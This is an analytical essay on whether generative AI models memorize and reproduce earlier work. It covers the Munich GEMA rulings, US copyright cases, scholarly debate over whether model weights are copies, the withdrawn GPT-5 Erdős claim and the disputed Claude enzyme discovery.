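Suno argued that its model holds only "mathematically learned patterns and generalized features" and that the users' prompts accounted for any similarity. The court called GEMA's prompts "simple and open-ended". The Decoder finds that description questionable because the prompts included the full lyrics and the title, which leave little doubt about which song GEMA wanted, and someone making original music would be unlikely to enter them.

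The Decoder's objection is fair about ordinary use, but it does little to weaken the finding of memorization. A title and lyrics can lead a model to a particular melody only if it has already learned that melody. The syllables do suggest a rhythm, and the style makes some notes more likely than others, but a chance match becomes less likely with every further note, as it does with every further token of text. A few matching notes would therefore be weak evidence, while a matching verse would be very strong evidence. The control that researchers used for books would strengthen the inference further. They could give Suno the lyrics of songs released after its training and check how often the music resembles the real tune.

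Higher courts could still overturn both rulings. The Decoder reports that the Suno judgment is not final, and the summary on Mondaq discusses what will follow if the OpenAI judgment is upheld.

### Why American authors had weaker evidence

The Munich court also applied US law to the training that Suno had done in the United States, and rejected the company's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Two American judges had accepted that defence in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors had sued over the use of their books as training data. The Munich court said those cases were different because little or nothing of the books had reached users through the outputs.

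In *Bartz*, the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. In *Kadrey*, the judge noted that even prompts designed to draw out training text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

That result depended on who sued. Llama 3.1 70B has hardly memorized *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. The evidence would have been very different if J. K. Rowling had sued over the same model. The *Kadrey* finding is about particular books and the Munich findings about particular songs, so they don't contradict each other about what generative models can do.

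American plaintiffs have also tried to win without showing a specific copy, but have mostly failed. Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe several attempts in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. One group of authors argued that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing adaptation of those books, and a court dismissed the claim in 2024. Courts have generally rejected the argument that a model infringes simply because it was trained on protected works.

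Claims based on specific outputs have gone further. In 2025, a New York court refused to dismiss the *New York Times*'s claim that outputs of OpenAI's models were substantially similar to its articles. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claim would succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the court did not find that the models had copied anything. The parties still disagree about whether prompts designed to make a model reproduce an article reflect normal use. More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending, and Lemley and Cooper report that a growing number concern outputs.

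### Whether the model itself is a copy

A company's liability depends only on its model's outputs unless the weights themselves are legally a copy of a song. If they are, the company may be liable even when a filter keeps the song from every user, and anyone who publishes the weights may be distributing copies.

Under US law, a copy is a physical object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, either directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model meets this definition for every work it has memorized. Nobody can read a song by looking at the model's weights, but a music file also requires a machine to play it.

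In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that weights contain information about training data but deny that extracting a work proves the weights contain a copy. They compare the weights to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. The file holds all the information in the original, but it arguably isn't a copy because nobody can get the work out of it. By contrast, any standard program can play a music file, and the listener doesn't need to know the song already.

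Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction requires prior knowledge of the material being extracted. Researchers who extracted *The Great Gatsby* used passages from the book as prompts. In its London lawsuit against the company behind Stable Diffusion, Getty Images got the model to reproduce its trademark with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. Haviv and colleagues also point to experiments that reconstruct pictures from scans of a viewer's brain. The scans contain information about the picture, but the software fills the gaps with what it has learned about pictures in general, and few people would call the brain a copy.

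The comparison with encryption fits only memorized text that is hard to extract. A passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to generate is close to an encrypted file. But Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words and a list of chapter headings. Many readers could supply the headings from the book's contents page, so a user needs no secret key to get the text.

Haviv and colleagues' second argument is that the user who types the prompt makes the copy. American courts usually hold a person liable for copying only if that person chose to make the copy. They compare the user to the subscribers of a cable company that recorded programmes on its own servers. The court in that case held that the subscribers made the copies because they chose what to record. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Suno because the company had selected the songs and built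 the model. The cable comparison is also incomplete, since a subscriber picks a programme that a broadcaster is already sending, whereas Suno's model supplied melodies that were not in the prompt.

Haviv and colleagues argue more convincingly that memorization is a poor measure of infringement. Researchers have extracted phone numbers and other facts from models, but copyright does not protect facts. A new picture of a recognizable character such as Super Mario, however, may infringe without copying any training image, as with the pictures of Darth Vader in Telford. Copyright protects a factual news report mainly against near-exact copying, but it protects a novel's developed characters and plot even against rewording. Haviv and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start from the output and ask whether it resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance persists when the prompt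 changes, and whether a similar output would have arisen without access to the original.

The last of these questions is the hardest to answer because it would require retraining the model without the original or anything derived from it (a leave-one-out experiment). The argument from chance can replace this experiment for a long verbatim passage, which a model is very unlikely to produce by coincidence, but there is no comparable substitute for a character that appears in thousands of fan drawings.

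Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The same model could then be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

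The approach fits the evidence better than a single answer for all works, but someone has to decide what counts as straightforward. If a judge set the threshold at one run in a hundred, nearly all of *Harry Potter* would count as being in Llama 3.1 70B. Less than half would count at a threshold of one run in two. The result would also change with the length of the prompt, and perhaps with new extraction methods.

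No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper. The two European courts that have considered the question disagree. The Munich court found that ChatGPT's models contained song lyrics, while the English High Court ruled in 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. The cases involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence, so both rulings could be right about the model each court considered.

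### Solutions that were already in print

The source of an output may also lie outside the model. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that lists the problems and records which are still open, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil then withdrew the post.

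The model's answers were useful because Bloom had not known about the papers. The mistake was to describe a successful literature search as a series of new proofs. It was quick to correct because the answers cited the papers, and anyone who opened them could see that the problem had been solved and when.

If GPT-5 had written out a proof without citing a source, the dispute would have been much harder to settle. A mathematician would have had to find the earlier paper, which might use different terms or solve the problem only in passing. Finding it would show that the result was not new, but not how the model arrived at the proof. The model might have retrieved the paper from the web, memorized it during training, or worked out the proof independently. A log of the model's searches would settle whether it had retrieved the paper. To distinguish the other two possibilities, someone would have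 to search the training data, and even a match would not rule out that the model had worked out the proof independently.

The case also shows that an "open" label in a catalogue is weak evidence that a solution is new to the world, because the label records what one person knew at one time.

### An enzyme system and a private account

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents, copies of the model each working on its own, had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents were prompted to find "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of them, picked 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20. One report described an enzyme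 whose gene sits next to another gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but says Claude appears to be the first to have recognized the repeats and the second gene's protein as parts of one system. The system's function is still unknown.

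Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reports his statement that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. He says he discovered the enzymes in 2022. His group called the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published them. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR.

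Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. The first statement does not conflict with Mestre's account, since he agrees that his results were unpublished.

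The two sides are arguing about who found the system first and whether Claude found it without Mestre's help. Dated drafts and analyses could settle who was first, but Mestre kept his on a private account, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot yet compare them with Anthropic's results. Even if the drafts prove that Mestre was years ahead, Claude could still have found the system independently.

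Mestre says he has no proof that Anthropic used his data. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew about these sequences and steered the agents towards them with data they had prepared. Other researchers also doubt how independent the agents were. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

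The match between the two findings does little to rule out a third possibility, independent rediscovery. Two biologists who examine the same virus will find the same repeats, because the repeats are in its DNA. A shared melody is stronger evidence of copying, because composers have countless melodies to choose from and will almost never write the same long one without having heard each other's work. According to The Insider's summary, Mestre's group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

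Details that the DNA does not determine would be better evidence of copying. If an agent's report had used the name "jumbotron", repeated an error from Mestre's drafts or followed their wording, chance would be a poor explanation. The drafts would also be unusually good test material, because the DNA does not determine their wording and they were never published. If a model could continue them word for word from an opening sentence, it would very probably have trained on them or on something copied from them. A failure to continue them would prove little, since a model can learn a fact without the wording.

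Anthropic also offers evidence from inside the model. The preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the agents' session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA sequences directly and recognizing unusual repeats. It attributes this to specific internal signals, in a model called Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the work on circuit tracing, is a coauthor.

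This evidence makes it less likely that the agent simply recited a description from memory. It is weaker on what Mestre disputes, because a model could have signals that respond to repeats and still have learned from somebody's notes that this family of enzymes deserved attention. The transcripts are better evidence of whether the scientists steered the agents, if they include everything the scientists gave them, such as the choice of database and any filtering beforehand. So far all this evidence comes from Anthropic, and other scientists have not formally reviewed it.

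A user's own material can reach an output by several routes, and confirming each route requires different records. If Claude had described the jumbotrons in a conversation with Mestre, the likely source would be his manuscript or folders, and the record of that conversation could confirm it. The material could have reached Anthropic's agents from his account only through the training data of a later model, or through a person or program with access to the account. Only Anthropic has the training and access records that could rule these out. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* accurately concludes that there is no established evidence that the company used his work, but outsiders cannot obtain such evidence.

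### How such cases come to light

In each dispute that involved an earlier work, somebody who knew that work recognized it. GEMA represents the songwriters, Bloom maintains the list of problems, and Mestre learned of Anthropic's announcement from other experts who knew his research. If a model copied an obscure blog post or rediscovered the contents of an abandoned thesis, its output might never reach anyone who knew the earlier work.

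Disputed outputs are a very unrepresentative sample of what models produce. Plaintiffs pick works that are valuable and easy to recognize, and such works tend to be repeated across the web, which makes a model more likely to memorize them. Plaintiffs also choose the prompts. A rights holder who gets copies of six songs would sue over those six whether it had tested 1,000 songs, which would suggest a copying rate of 0.6%, or only those six, which would suggest 100%. Even the 0.6% would apply only to prompts that name the song and supply its words, not to requests for something new.

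Counting accusations doesn't show how common the problem is either. A few weeks before the enzyme dispute, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. elDiarioAR reports that the announcement drew suspicions that the solution relied on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians. Two such complaints so close together may mean that models often absorb their users' ideas, or that researchers have begun to look for cases where they do.

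A single well-documented case of a model returning a song's lyrics in response to a short request is enough to refute its developer's claim that the model stores only general patterns. The developer can still claim that such cases are rare, and evidence about nine sets of lyrics gives a court no basis for deciding whether that is true.
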